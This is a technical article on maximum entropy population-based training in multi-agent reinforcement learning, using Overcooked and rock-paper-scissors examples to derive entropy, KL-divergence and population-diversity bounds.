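# Maximising the entropy of a population of policies to cover diverse opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

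## Why agents are trained against populations, and the measures of difference involved

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and each learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Agents that learn together often play well with one another but badly with anyone else. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) is one remedy. It first trains a population of agents whose combined choices spread over many different actions, as measured by entropy, and then trains a single final agent alongside all of them. The argument for rewarding entropy starts from the fact that the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is never negative.

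### Policies and returns in two games

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard setup. At each time step, an agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action from a set A. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of picking action a in state s. The agent then receives a numerical reward and the next state. The sequence of states and actions over an episode is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

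When a second agent is present, a policy's return also depends on that agent's actions. Let J(π, π′) be the expected return of π when it plays with π′. The co-player is the other agent, either a partner, who shares the learner's goal, or an opponent, who has a conflicting one.

Cooperation with partners is usually tested in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry the dish to a serving counter. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, so a pair that serves five soups in a 400-step episode gets an undiscounted return of 100 each. At every step a cook has six possible actions: move up, down, left or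 right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, such as by picking up an onion or setting one down. The state consists of where the cooks stand, what they carry and what the pots contain. There are five kitchens, some cramped and some with a wall that forces the cooks to hand things across.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of a game with opponents. It has one state and three actions. The winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a tie.

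### Self-play and what goes wrong with it

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with or against copies of itself. The method needs no human data and has produced very strong programs for Go and chess. In Overcooked, it produces pairs of agents that score extremely well together. Carroll and colleagues paired such agents with a model of human play, a network trained by behaviour cloning to predict the action a person took in each state. With this partner, the self-play agents struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated a person in the same role.

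In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, whereas people use both. The agent would wait for its human partner to deal with the soup in the top pot while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on traffic flowing in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people who came the other way until the person gave up. A policy that always uses the top pot, when paired with itself, almost never reaches a state in which its partner is filling the bottom pot. It therefore gets almost no training in that state, and its behaviour there is more or less accidental. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use distributional shift.

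The pattern held but was weaker when 60 real people replaced the human model. An agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained alongside a model cloned from human play beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. The researchers guess that people adapt to a stubborn partner, which the cloned model could not do.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much self-play overfits to the training partner. They repeated the same training with different random seeds, then paired players from different runs. In laser tag, where each player scores by tagging the other with a beam of light, the average reward fell by 34.2% on one small map and by 71.7% on a larger one where the players saw less of each other. It fell by only 0.3% in a game of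 gathering apples and 2.2% in one of finding a path. Lanctot and colleagues presume that those two games need no coordination. That seems right, and it limits the overfitting to games where the best action depends on what the partner does.

Carroll and colleagues thought that strictly competitive games might avoid this problem, because an opponent's mistakes help an agent, whereas a partner's mistakes hurt it. They illustrate this with a small game tree. A competitive agent picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. A cooperative agent picks the branch worth 8 with a perfect partner, but both get 1 if the partner blunders.

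Competitive games have a difficulty of their own, because an agent trained to beat its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose the current policy in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper then earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so the best response (the policy that scores highest against a given co-player) is always to play paper. The best response to that is scissors, then rock, then paper again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, describes such an agent as "chasing its tail". Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play works if beating the latest version of the agent implies beating all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in non-transitive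 games, where A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. Whichever of the single-action policies a developer keeps, some opponent will beat it every time. Only the policy that plays each action with probability one third has zero exploitability, meaning that no opponent can beat it on average.

Self-play fails in the two games for different reasons. Overcooked has several good ways of working together, and self-play settles on one of them. In rock-paper-scissors, no single action is good against every opponent.

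### A population first, then a final agent

In both cases the learner meets too few co-players, and the obvious solution is to supply more. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest version of this procedure for partners, called Fictitious Co-Play.

In stage one, 32 self-play agents were trained independently. They differed only in their random seed, which was enough for them to arrive at different arbitrary conventions, such as which side to pass on. Three snapshots of each agent were kept: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final reward, and one from the end. The snapshots represent partners of low, medium and high skill, and they require no extra training.

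In stage two they froze all of these policies and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the objective for a population of K partners π₁, …, π_K as

maximise over π:  (1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ).

Freezing the partners matters because the new agent then has to adapt to them. If the partners kept learning, they would adapt to the new agent, and all the agents would drift towards a shared convention. Strouse and colleagues point out that this tends to happen in population play, where a group of agents trains together.

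The make-up of the pool also matters. When Strouse and colleagues removed the early snapshots, leaving only fully trained partners, the final agent's deliveries with a cloned human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 soups per episode. Even a large pool can lack partners who behave like the people the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves there, so partners trained to maximise the game's reward all cook onion soup. A person who dislikes onions will still cook tomato soup, and the final agent ruins it because it has never seen a partner do this.

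Stage one therefore has to produce variety deliberately, which MEP does by rewarding the members for the entropy of their mean policy, the average of their action probabilities in each state. Researchers developed the argument for variety mainly for partners, but have since extended it to opponents. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts MEP to generate adversaries, training them one after another and rewarding each for diverging from the average of those before it.

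### Entropy, cross-entropy and two divergences

All the measures that follow compare probabilities over a finite set of actions in a single state. For example, a cook holding an onion must choose between the top pot and the bottom pot. Cook p chooses the top pot with probability 0.9 and the bottom pot with probability 0.1, while cook q chooses each with probability 0.5. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

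**Entropy** measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the actions and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. For the two cooks, H(p) = 0.325 and H(q) = ln 2 = 0.693. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. The maximum, for a policy that treats all actions alike, is the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 1.792 for the six actions of Overcooked.

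**Cross-entropy** measures how badly one distribution predicts draws from another:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) ln q(a).

If p is acting and an observer expects q, the observer's average surprise is H(p, q) = 0.693. If q is acting and the observer expects p, it is H(q, p) = 1.204, because half the time the cook does something to which the observer gave only one chance in ten. Carroll and colleagues used cross-entropy in this way to score how well various agents predicted their human players' moves. The self-play agents predicted them poorly and the models cloned from human play did decently, which fits the idea that self-play agents expect everyone to behave like themselves.

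**KL divergence** is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from having the wrong expectation, over and above the actor's own randomness:

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)].

Here KL(p‖q) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, whereas KL(q‖p) = 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If a third cook r always uses the top pot, KL(r‖q) is only 0.693, but KL(q‖r) is infinite because q sometimes takes an action that r never takes.

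The proof that KL divergence is never negative needs one fact about logarithms: ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. If q gives zero probability to something p does, the divergence is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, summing over the actions that p sometimes takes,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)] ≤ Σ p(a) [q(a)/p(a) − 1] = Σ q(a) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities in q add up to at most 1 over any set of actions. For the divergence to be zero, q(a) must equal p(a) for every action in the sum. No probability is then left for other actions, so the two distributions are the same. Equivalently, H(p, q) ≥ H(p), which means that no distribution predicts an actor's actions better, on average, than the actor's true probabilities.

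**Jensen-Shannon divergence** removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)].

For the first two cooks, m is (0.7, 0.3), which has entropy 0.611, so the divergence is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, because m(a) is always at least half of p(a) and half of q(a), so the ratios inside the logarithms are at most 2.

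The Jensen-Shannon divergence of n policies is the average KL divergence from each policy to their mean policy. It equals the entropy of the mean policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies, and it cannot exceed ln n. If one rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each has entropy 0 and their mean policy is uniform. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore ln 3 ≈ 1.099, the largest possible for three policies. The KL divergence between any two of them is infinite.

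### Where the ideas came from

Entropy came into reinforcement learning as a way to stop a single agent from settling too early. Mnih and colleagues credit the idea to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. They added the entropy of the policy to their own training objective and found that it improved exploration, because it discouraged the agent from committing prematurely to a poor but fixed way of acting. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trace through work by Ziebart and Toussaint in 2008 and 2009, makes entropy part of the goal itself:

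J(π) = Σₜ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ))].

The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. When α = 0, the agent maximises reward alone. With α above zero, an agent with two equally good actions will take each half the time.

The use of populations in competitive games has a separate, older history. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, traces fictitious play to Brown in 1951. In fictitious play, the player responds to an even mixture of all earlier policies. In two-player zero-sum games this mixture converges to an equilibrium, which breaks the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Lanctot and colleagues generalised this into a method that keeps adding approximate best responses to a growing set. In laser tag, a parallel version cut the loss from playing an unfamiliar agent from 34.2% to 5.5% on the small map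 and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the larger one. For StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues built a "league" of almost 900 players, some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The resulting agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) combined the two lines of research by applying the entropy bonus from single-agent learning to the mean policy of a whole population. "Zero-shot" means that the final agent must cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. This method and Fictitious Co-Play are still standard baselines. Teiletche and colleagues compare their own populations with both, as does *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026).

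## From a non-negative KL divergence to an entropy reward

An entropy bonus in an agent's reward looks less arbitrary as one term of KL(p‖q), the KL divergence between a learned distribution p and a target q. The argument for entropy depends on the target. A target that favours high-reward actions leads to the usual sum of reward and entropy, while a uniform target leads to entropy alone. In the argument that Zhao and colleagues give for MEP, the population's own members serve as the target.

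Three rock-paper-scissors players illustrate this. The rock player chooses rock with probability 0.8 and paper and scissors with probability 0.1 each, or (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for short. The paper player's policy is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the scissors player's is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each has an entropy of 0.639. Their mean policy is uniform, with an entropy of ln 3 = 1.099.

### A target that favours high reward

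Take one agent in one state, where action a earns r(a). Let the target q give more probability to actions that earn more:

q(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α).

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature α sets how sharply the target prefers the best action. The learned distribution is the agent's policy π. Writing out the divergence gives

KL(π‖q) = Σ π(a) ln π(a) − Σ π(a) ln q(a)

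= −H(π) − (1/α) Σ π(a) r(a) + ln Z.

This cannot be negative, as the previous section proved. Multiplying by α and rearranging gives

E[r(a)] + α H(π) ≤ α ln Z.

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy, and the left-hand side is smaller by α KL(π‖q). An agent that increases its reward plus α times its entropy therefore reduces its KL divergence from the target q, and it reaches the maximum only when π = q.

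Suppose the opponent plays scissors two thirds of the time, rock one third and paper never. Rock then earns 2/3 a round on average, while paper and scissors each lose 1/3. At a temperature of α = 1/ln 8, or about 0.481, the three exponentials are 4, ½ and ½, so Z = 5 and the target is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). This is the rock player's policy. It earns 0.467 a round, and its entropy adds 0.481 × 0.639 = 0.307, for a total of 0.774, which is the maximum, α ln 5. A policy that always plays rock earns more, 0.667, but has no entropy, so it falls 0.107 short of the maximum. The uniform policy earns nothing and gets 0.528 from its entropy, so it falls 0.246 short.

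The same argument works for whole trajectories, as Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show. Their target multiplies the probability that the environment produces a given sequence of states by the exponential of the total reward. The learned distribution multiplies the same environment probabilities by the policy's action probabilities. The environment's part cancels in the ratio, which leaves the maximum entropy objective from single-agent learning:

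Σₜ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ))] ≤ α ln Z.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats this as an inference problem. Each step has a yes-or-no variable, "optimality", whose probability of being yes is proportional to exp(r/α). The target is the distribution over trajectories given a yes at every step. Because exp(r/α) is a valid probability only if the reward is zero or less, *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes negative rewards. This assumption does not restrict games of fixed length, since subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best.

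When outcomes are random, a policy may be unable to match the target distribution. Suppose an agent can take 1 point for certain or a gamble that pays 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Both are worth 1 point on average. At α = 1 the target gives the certain point a weight of e, about 2.7, and the gamble a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, about 2,200. Because the target conditions on success, the gamble is almost certain to pay off under it. No policy can change the gamble's odds, so no policy can match the target or attain the bound α ln Z. Maximising reward plus entropy sensibly chooses each option half the time. Levine therefore distinguishes deterministic environments, where the maximum entropy objective is exact inference, from random ones, where it is variational inference, a search for the closest distribution of a permitted kind. Here, the permitted distributions are those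 that leave the environment's probabilities unchanged.

### Joint policies and models of other agents

With several agents, the target distribution is over joint actions, one action for each agent. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) do this in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for teams with a shared reward, where the learned distribution is the team's joint policy. Because the agents choose their actions independently given the state, the entropy of the joint policy is the sum of the agents' entropies, and the objective becomes the shared reward plus α times that sum.

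In many games, agents that choose independently also cannot reach the target. If two cooks earn a point when they both go to the top pot or both go to the bottom pot, then at a low temperature the target puts almost half its probability on each of those outcomes. Two cooks who choose separately cannot produce that distribution. Liu and colleagues prove only that their method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the exponential target given the other agents' policies. There may be several such equilibria, and some may be poor. The entropy term helps in practice. In a small game with equilibria worth 5, 10 and 20, where the players began by favouring the one worth 5, standard methods settled there, while the entropy-maximising method reached the one worth 20.

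A team can train its joint policy directly, but an agent that faces an independent opponent controls only its own half. Wen and colleagues handle this by splitting the joint policy into the agent's own policy π(a|s) and a model ρ(b|s, a) of how the opponent will answer action a with action b. Both parts are learned, and the target is still the exponential of the agent's own reward. Minimising the divergence with respect to the model gives

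ρ(b|s, a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a, b)),

where Q is the agent's expected return, with later entropy included, after the pair of actions a and b.

This formula contains only the agent's own return, so it predicts that the opponent will tend to do whatever suits the agent. Wen, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, make this point about cooperative games, where this assumption is reasonable. In rock-paper-scissors the assumption is backwards. If Q is the payoff of a single round and the agent plays rock, the formula predicts that the opponent will play scissors 67% of the time, rock 24% and paper 9%, whereas an opponent who expected rock would play paper.

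Wen and colleagues' tests fit this reading but do not settle it. In a game with a shared reward and two peaks, worth 0 and 10, their agents reached the higher peak while almost all the other methods got stuck on the lower one. In competitive tasks, their agents beat every rival method but one, and did especially badly in a task built on deception. Wen and colleagues attribute that to the rival's access to other agents' policies during training. An opponent model that expects help may also have contributed.

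Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, correct the optimism with a second KL divergence. Their agent maximises, at each step,

reward + H(π(·|s, b)) − KL(ρ(·|s)‖P(·|s)).

The opponent model ρ is learned, and its target P is the frequencies with which the agent has seen the others act. Tian and colleagues argue that without this term the agent would model ideal partners and play its best response to them instead of to the real ones. The optimal model multiplies each observed frequency by the exponential of how good that action is for the agent, then normalises. Suppose a partner has gone to the top pot 90% of the time, and the agent would be 1 point better off if the partner went to the bottom one. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e = 0.27, so the model gives the bottom pot a probability of 23% instead of 10%. The model is still optimistic,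 but the observed frequencies limit how much. Tian and colleagues define the method for cooperative games, and their proof of convergence requires a symmetric game with a single best outcome.

Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Variational Stochastic Games*, drop the requirement of a shared reward. (This Zhao is not the Zhao of MEP.) Each agent has its own optimality variable, which depends on its own reward, and the target for its opponent model is the other agents' real policies. The best response follows from the same step as before. The agent's objective equals a constant minus a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the best policy is the exponential one. Entropy lies between 0 and ln|A| at each step, where |A| is the number of actions. Over T steps, an agent that maximises reward plus entropy can therefore lose at most T ln|A| in reward compared with one that maximises reward alone. The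 result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain more than that amount by changing its own policy.

The guarantee is loose in long games. For a 400-step Overcooked episode with six actions, it comes to 400 × 1.792 = 717 points, or almost 36 soups, whereas good agents deliver about ten. With a temperature α it shrinks to αT ln|A|, which is about 7 points at α = 0.01. The proof also computes returns using opponents' actions drawn from the agent's own model of them, so the guarantee may not hold for real opponents if that model is wrong.

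All these methods use the entropy of agents who act at the same time. MEP averages over policies that could each fill the same seat. The derivation carries over in a simple case: one state, with every member of the population facing the same fixed co-player. The members' average reward is then the reward of their mean policy π̄, and

average reward + α × population entropy = α ln Z − α KL(π̄‖q).

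The learned distribution is now the mean policy, so no single member has to resemble the target. Against a uniform opponent in rock-paper-scissors, for example, every action earns 0 on average, so the target is uniform. Each of the three players alone scores 0.481 × 0.639 = 0.307, but their mean policy reaches the maximum of 0.528.

### A uniform target

When all rewards are equal, reward drops out of the argument. Let u be the distribution that gives each of the |A| actions a probability of 1/|A|. With u as the target and π as the learned policy,

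KL(π‖u) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) |A|] = ln|A| − H(π).

Since the divergence is never negative, entropy is at most ln|A|. Raising a policy's entropy lowers its divergence from uniform play by the same amount. The rock player's divergence is 1.099 − 0.639 = 0.460 nats, while the mean policy of the three players has a divergence of 0.

Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, start from a more general objective, reward minus KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ can be any reference policy. If π₀ is uniform, this equals reward plus entropy, up to a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore a penalty for departing from the uniform policy, and the designer could choose a different reference. Tian and colleagues use observed frequencies as the reference for the model of the opponent, rather than for the agent's own policy. A policy cloned from human play could also serve as the reference.

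Uniformly random play is a good strategy in rock-paper-scissors, but in Overcooked it delivers almost no soup because the players wander and press "interact" at random. Entropy is therefore useful in Overcooked only in combination with the game's reward, and α sets the balance between the two. Applying the entropy bonus to a population's mean policy further reduces the need for random play, because each member can act purposefully as long as the members' goals differ.

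### The population's own members as targets

Zhao and colleagues do not start from a target outside the population. They start from two things they want of its members: that each should vary its own play, and that they should differ from one another. Population diversity adds up the two. For n members π₁, …, πₙ in a given state, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(πᵢ‖πⱼ).

The double sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, which contributes 0. In the example, the divergence between any two different players is 0.7 × ln 8 = 1.456. Six of the nine pairs consist of different players, so the average divergence is 0.970. Adding the average entropy of 0.639 gives a population diversity of 1.609.

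They prove in four steps that population diversity is at least as large as population entropy, which is the entropy of the mean policy.

1. Replace each KL(πᵢ‖πⱼ) by the cross-entropy H(πᵢ, πⱼ) minus the entropy H(πᵢ). The entropies cancel against the first term of the definition. Population diversity is therefore the average cross-entropy over all pairs, (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ H(πᵢ, πⱼ).

2. Write out the cross-entropies and sum over i. Since (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a) = π̄(a), this gives −Σₐ π̄(a) · (1/n) Σⱼ ln πⱼ(a).

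3. Apply Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average: (1/n) Σⱼ ln πⱼ(a) ≤ ln π̄(a).

4. Because of the minus sign, substituting the larger quantity can only lower the total. Population diversity is therefore at least −Σₐ π̄(a) ln π̄(a) = H(π̄), which is the population entropy.

For the action rock, the three logarithms are ln 0.8, ln 0.1 and ln 0.1, which average −1.609. The logarithm of the average probability is ln ⅓ = −1.099. Paper and scissors give the same two numbers, so population diversity is 1.609 and population entropy is 1.099.

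Suppose an observer expects a co-player to act like one randomly chosen member of the population, then meets another randomly chosen member. Step 1 shows that population diversity is this observer's average surprise at the co-player's actions. Population entropy is the average surprise of an observer who expects the mean policy instead. The first observer resembles an agent trained by self-play, which has practised with one kind of partner and then meets another.

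### What the inequality leaves out

Jensen's inequality shows that a gap exists without giving its size. Subtracting the end of the proof from the result of step 2 does:

population diversity − population entropy

= Σₐ π̄(a) [ln π̄(a) − (1/n) Σⱼ ln πⱼ(a)]

= (1/n) Σⱼ KL(π̄‖πⱼ).

The gap is the average KL divergence from the mean policy to the members. Like the earlier derivations, the theorem follows from the fact that KL divergence is never negative, here with the mean policy as the first argument and each member in turn as the second. The uniform and exponential targets stay fixed while the agent learns, but here both arguments depend on the members and change together in training. In the example, KL(u‖πⱼ) is 0.511 for each of the three players, so the gap is also 0.511.

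The gap is zero only if every member equals the mean policy, which means all the members are the same. Population entropy therefore equals population diversity only in that case, and the more the members differ, the more diversity it leaves out.

The same quantities are also used in the study of uncertainty, where several trained models predict the same outcome and researchers want to know how far to trust the predictions. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, introduced the gap to that field as "reverse mutual information". Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, proved that the average pairwise divergence equals the average divergence from the members to the mean plus the gap. For the three players, this gives 0.970 = 0.460 + 0.511, apart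 from rounding.

The part worth 0.460 is the population's Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, as noted earlier, equals population entropy minus average member entropy, here 1.099 − 0.639. To derive that identity, write H(π̄) as the average cross-entropy from each member to the mean, and split each cross-entropy into an entropy and a KL divergence. Population diversity then has three parts, of which population entropy keeps two:

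| Part of population diversity | Formula | Three players | In population entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member entropy | (1/n) Σ H(πᵢ) | 0.639 | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | (1/n) Σ KL(πᵢ‖π̄) | 0.460 | yes |
| Gap | (1/n) Σ KL(π̄‖πᵢ) | 0.511 | no |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a single action reveals about which policy chose it. Someone who knows the three policies, but not which one is playing, starts with probability ⅓ for each, an uncertainty of 1.099 nats. After seeing rock, the probabilities become 0.8 for the rock player and 0.1 for each of the others, which leaves 0.639 nats, so the action has removed 0.460. If the policies are identical, an action reveals nothing about which one chose it, however random they are. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the split to separate the variety among a population of language models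 from the randomness of repeated answers by a single model.

A designer who cares only about differences between members can reward the Jensen-Shannon divergence alone, as *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) does. This divergence equals population entropy minus average member entropy, so rewarding it penalises members for being random and pushes the three players towards pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors. A population entropy reward depends only on the sum of the divergence and the average member entropy.

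Cohen and colleagues reached almost the same bonus as MEP from a different starting point. They wanted to split one highly random policy into several purposeful ones, so they rewarded each member for its own entropy and for being easy to recognise. Member i's bonus for action a in state s is −ln πᵢ(a|s) + ln p(i|s, a), where p(i|s, a) is the probability that member i is playing, given the state and action. By Bayes' rule, p(i|s, a) = p(i|s) πᵢ(a|s) / π̄(a|s), where π̄ is the mean policy with each member weighted by p(i|s), the probability that it is the one playing in state s. The πᵢ(a|s) terms cancel, leaving a bonus of −ln π̄(a|s) + ln p(i|s). If all members visit a state equally often, ln p(i|s) is a constant and the rest is the population entropy bonus. Otherwise, ln p(i|s) favours states that other members rarely reach. MEP has no such term because it weights all members equally in every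 state.

### Why Zhao and colleagues reward the smaller quantity

Zhao and colleagues set out to increase population diversity, but they train on population entropy. They give two reasons. The KL divergence has no upper limit, which may keep training from converging. Comparing all pairs of members also takes a number of calculations that grows with the square of the population size, whereas population entropy needs only one pass over the members.

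The first reason is a strong one, as the three players show when they become more predictable:

| Policy of each player (favourite action, other two) | Average member entropy | Population entropy | Population diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓ each | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.8, 0.1 each | 0.639 | 1.099 | 1.609 |
| 0.98, 0.01 each | 0.112 | 1.099 | 3.077 |
| 1, 0 each | 0 | 1.099 | infinite |

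Between the second row and the third, the players change what they do in fewer than one round in five, but population diversity almost doubles. Each further tenfold cut in the probability of the rare actions adds about 1.5, although the players' behaviour hardly changes. An agent rewarded for population diversity could keep increasing its reward by making a rare action rarer, and eventually this bonus would exceed the reward for delivering soup. Population entropy, by contrast, cannot exceed ln|A|, which is 1.792 in Overcooked.

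An infinite value may be accurate in a measurement taken after training, but it is unusable in a reward. Schweighofer and colleagues see it as an advantage of the pairwise divergence that it becomes infinite when one model is certain of an outcome and another is certain of the opposite. They also object to the entropy of the mean because the truth is one of the candidate models and may look nothing like their average. This objection also applies to games, where the agent will meet a particular co-player and not an average one.

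The argument about computation is weaker. Step 2 of the proof already expresses population diversity without pairs, by multiplying each action's average probability across the members by its average log probability and summing over the actions. This also needs only one pass over the population. Even the pairwise calculation involves just 25 pairs in a population of five.

Raising population entropy raises a lower bound on population diversity, but MEP doesn't guarantee that population diversity itself rises, because the gap between the two can shrink at the same time. Suppose the three players each start by choosing their favourite action with probability 0.98, and training lowers that probability to 0.8. Population entropy stays at 1.099, while population diversity falls from 3.077 to 1.609.

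### From the bound to a reward for each action

A reinforcement learner needs a reward for each action, and entropy is a property of a whole distribution. The definition of the mean policy provides the link:

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a) ln π̄(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a) [−ln π̄(a)].

If a member drawn at random acts and receives −ln π̄(a) for its action a, its expected bonus is exactly the population entropy. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the game's reward R(s, a) with

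R(s, a) − α ln π̄(a|s).

The bonus is large for actions that the population as a whole seldom takes. With only the rock player and the paper player in the population, the mean policy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Before multiplying by α, rock and paper each earn a bonus of 0.799 and scissors earns 2.303. A third player that joins them earns the largest bonus by playing scissors. Once it has become the scissors player, every action earns the same bonus, 1.099.

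The bonus can be treated as an ordinary reward, even though each member's learning changes π̄. The derivative of the population entropy with respect to πᵢ(a) is −(1/n)(ln π̄(a) + 1). The 1 has no effect because a member's probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves the bonus, −ln π̄(a), divided by n. A member's expected bonus equals its entropy plus its KL divergence from the mean policy. This is at most ln|A| + ln n, because the mean gives every action at least 1/n of the probability that the member gives it.

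These identities hold within a single state. Zhao and colleagues write the objective for a whole game as the expected reward and entropy of an agent that follows the mean policy throughout, and they optimise it by training the members one at a time. The two are not the same, because following the mean policy amounts to drawing a new member at every step, while a population supplies one member for the whole episode. For example, two cooks who each carry onions straight to a different pot both deliver soup, but their mean policy chooses between the pots at random at each step and goes back and forth between them. Malinin and Gales draw the same distinction for models that produce sentences word by word, where averaging the models at every word gives a different distribution over sentences from averaging over whole sentences.

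Each member also trains with a copy of itself as its partner, so the members' average game score is no longer the score of their mean policy, even in a single state. If one cook always goes to the top pot and another always goes to the bottom pot, each coordinates perfectly with its copy, but two cooks who follow the mean policy choose the same pot only half the time. The bonus still correctly rewards population entropy in the states that the members visit, but the derivation does not provide a fixed target that the population as a whole approaches in a full game with partners.

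## What the derivation proves about coverage, and what it does not

Zhao and colleagues expect a more diverse population to cover more of what people do. A population covers actions if, in each state, some member takes each action that a co-player might take. It covers behaviours if, for each co-player the final agent will meet, some member plays the same way throughout the game. Population entropy is directly related to coverage of actions, but linking it to coverage of behaviours requires further assumptions.

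### Uniform play as a hedge

Suppose a designer knows nothing about the opponent except which actions it can take. The designer prepares for a distribution q, and the opponent may then play any distribution p. KL(p‖q) measures how badly the preparation fits the opponent's play. The uniform distribution gives a smaller worst-case divergence than any other q.

To prove this, write

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [1/q(a)] − H(p).

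Entropy is never negative, so the divergence is at most the sum. The sum is an average of the values ln [1/q(a)], so it is at most the largest of them, ln [1/min q(a)]. An opponent that always plays the action to which q gives the least probability reaches this limit, so this is the worst case. The smallest of |A| probabilities cannot exceed 1/|A|, so the worst case is at least ln|A|, and only the uniform distribution attains this minimum.

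In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform distribution has a worst-case divergence of 1.099. A designer who prepares for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) can face a divergence of ln 10 = 2.303, for example if the opponent always plays paper.

The same holds for log loss, the penalty −ln q(a) that a forecaster incurs when action a occurs. The expected log loss is the cross-entropy H(p, q), which equals ln|A| for a uniform forecast whatever the opponent does. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a more general result that they trace back to Topsøe in 1979. If a forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to some closed, convex set, the member of that set with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case expected log loss. *Computational Rationalization* (2013) extends this to the joint strategies of several players,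 where the set contains only strategies that satisfy a rationality condition.

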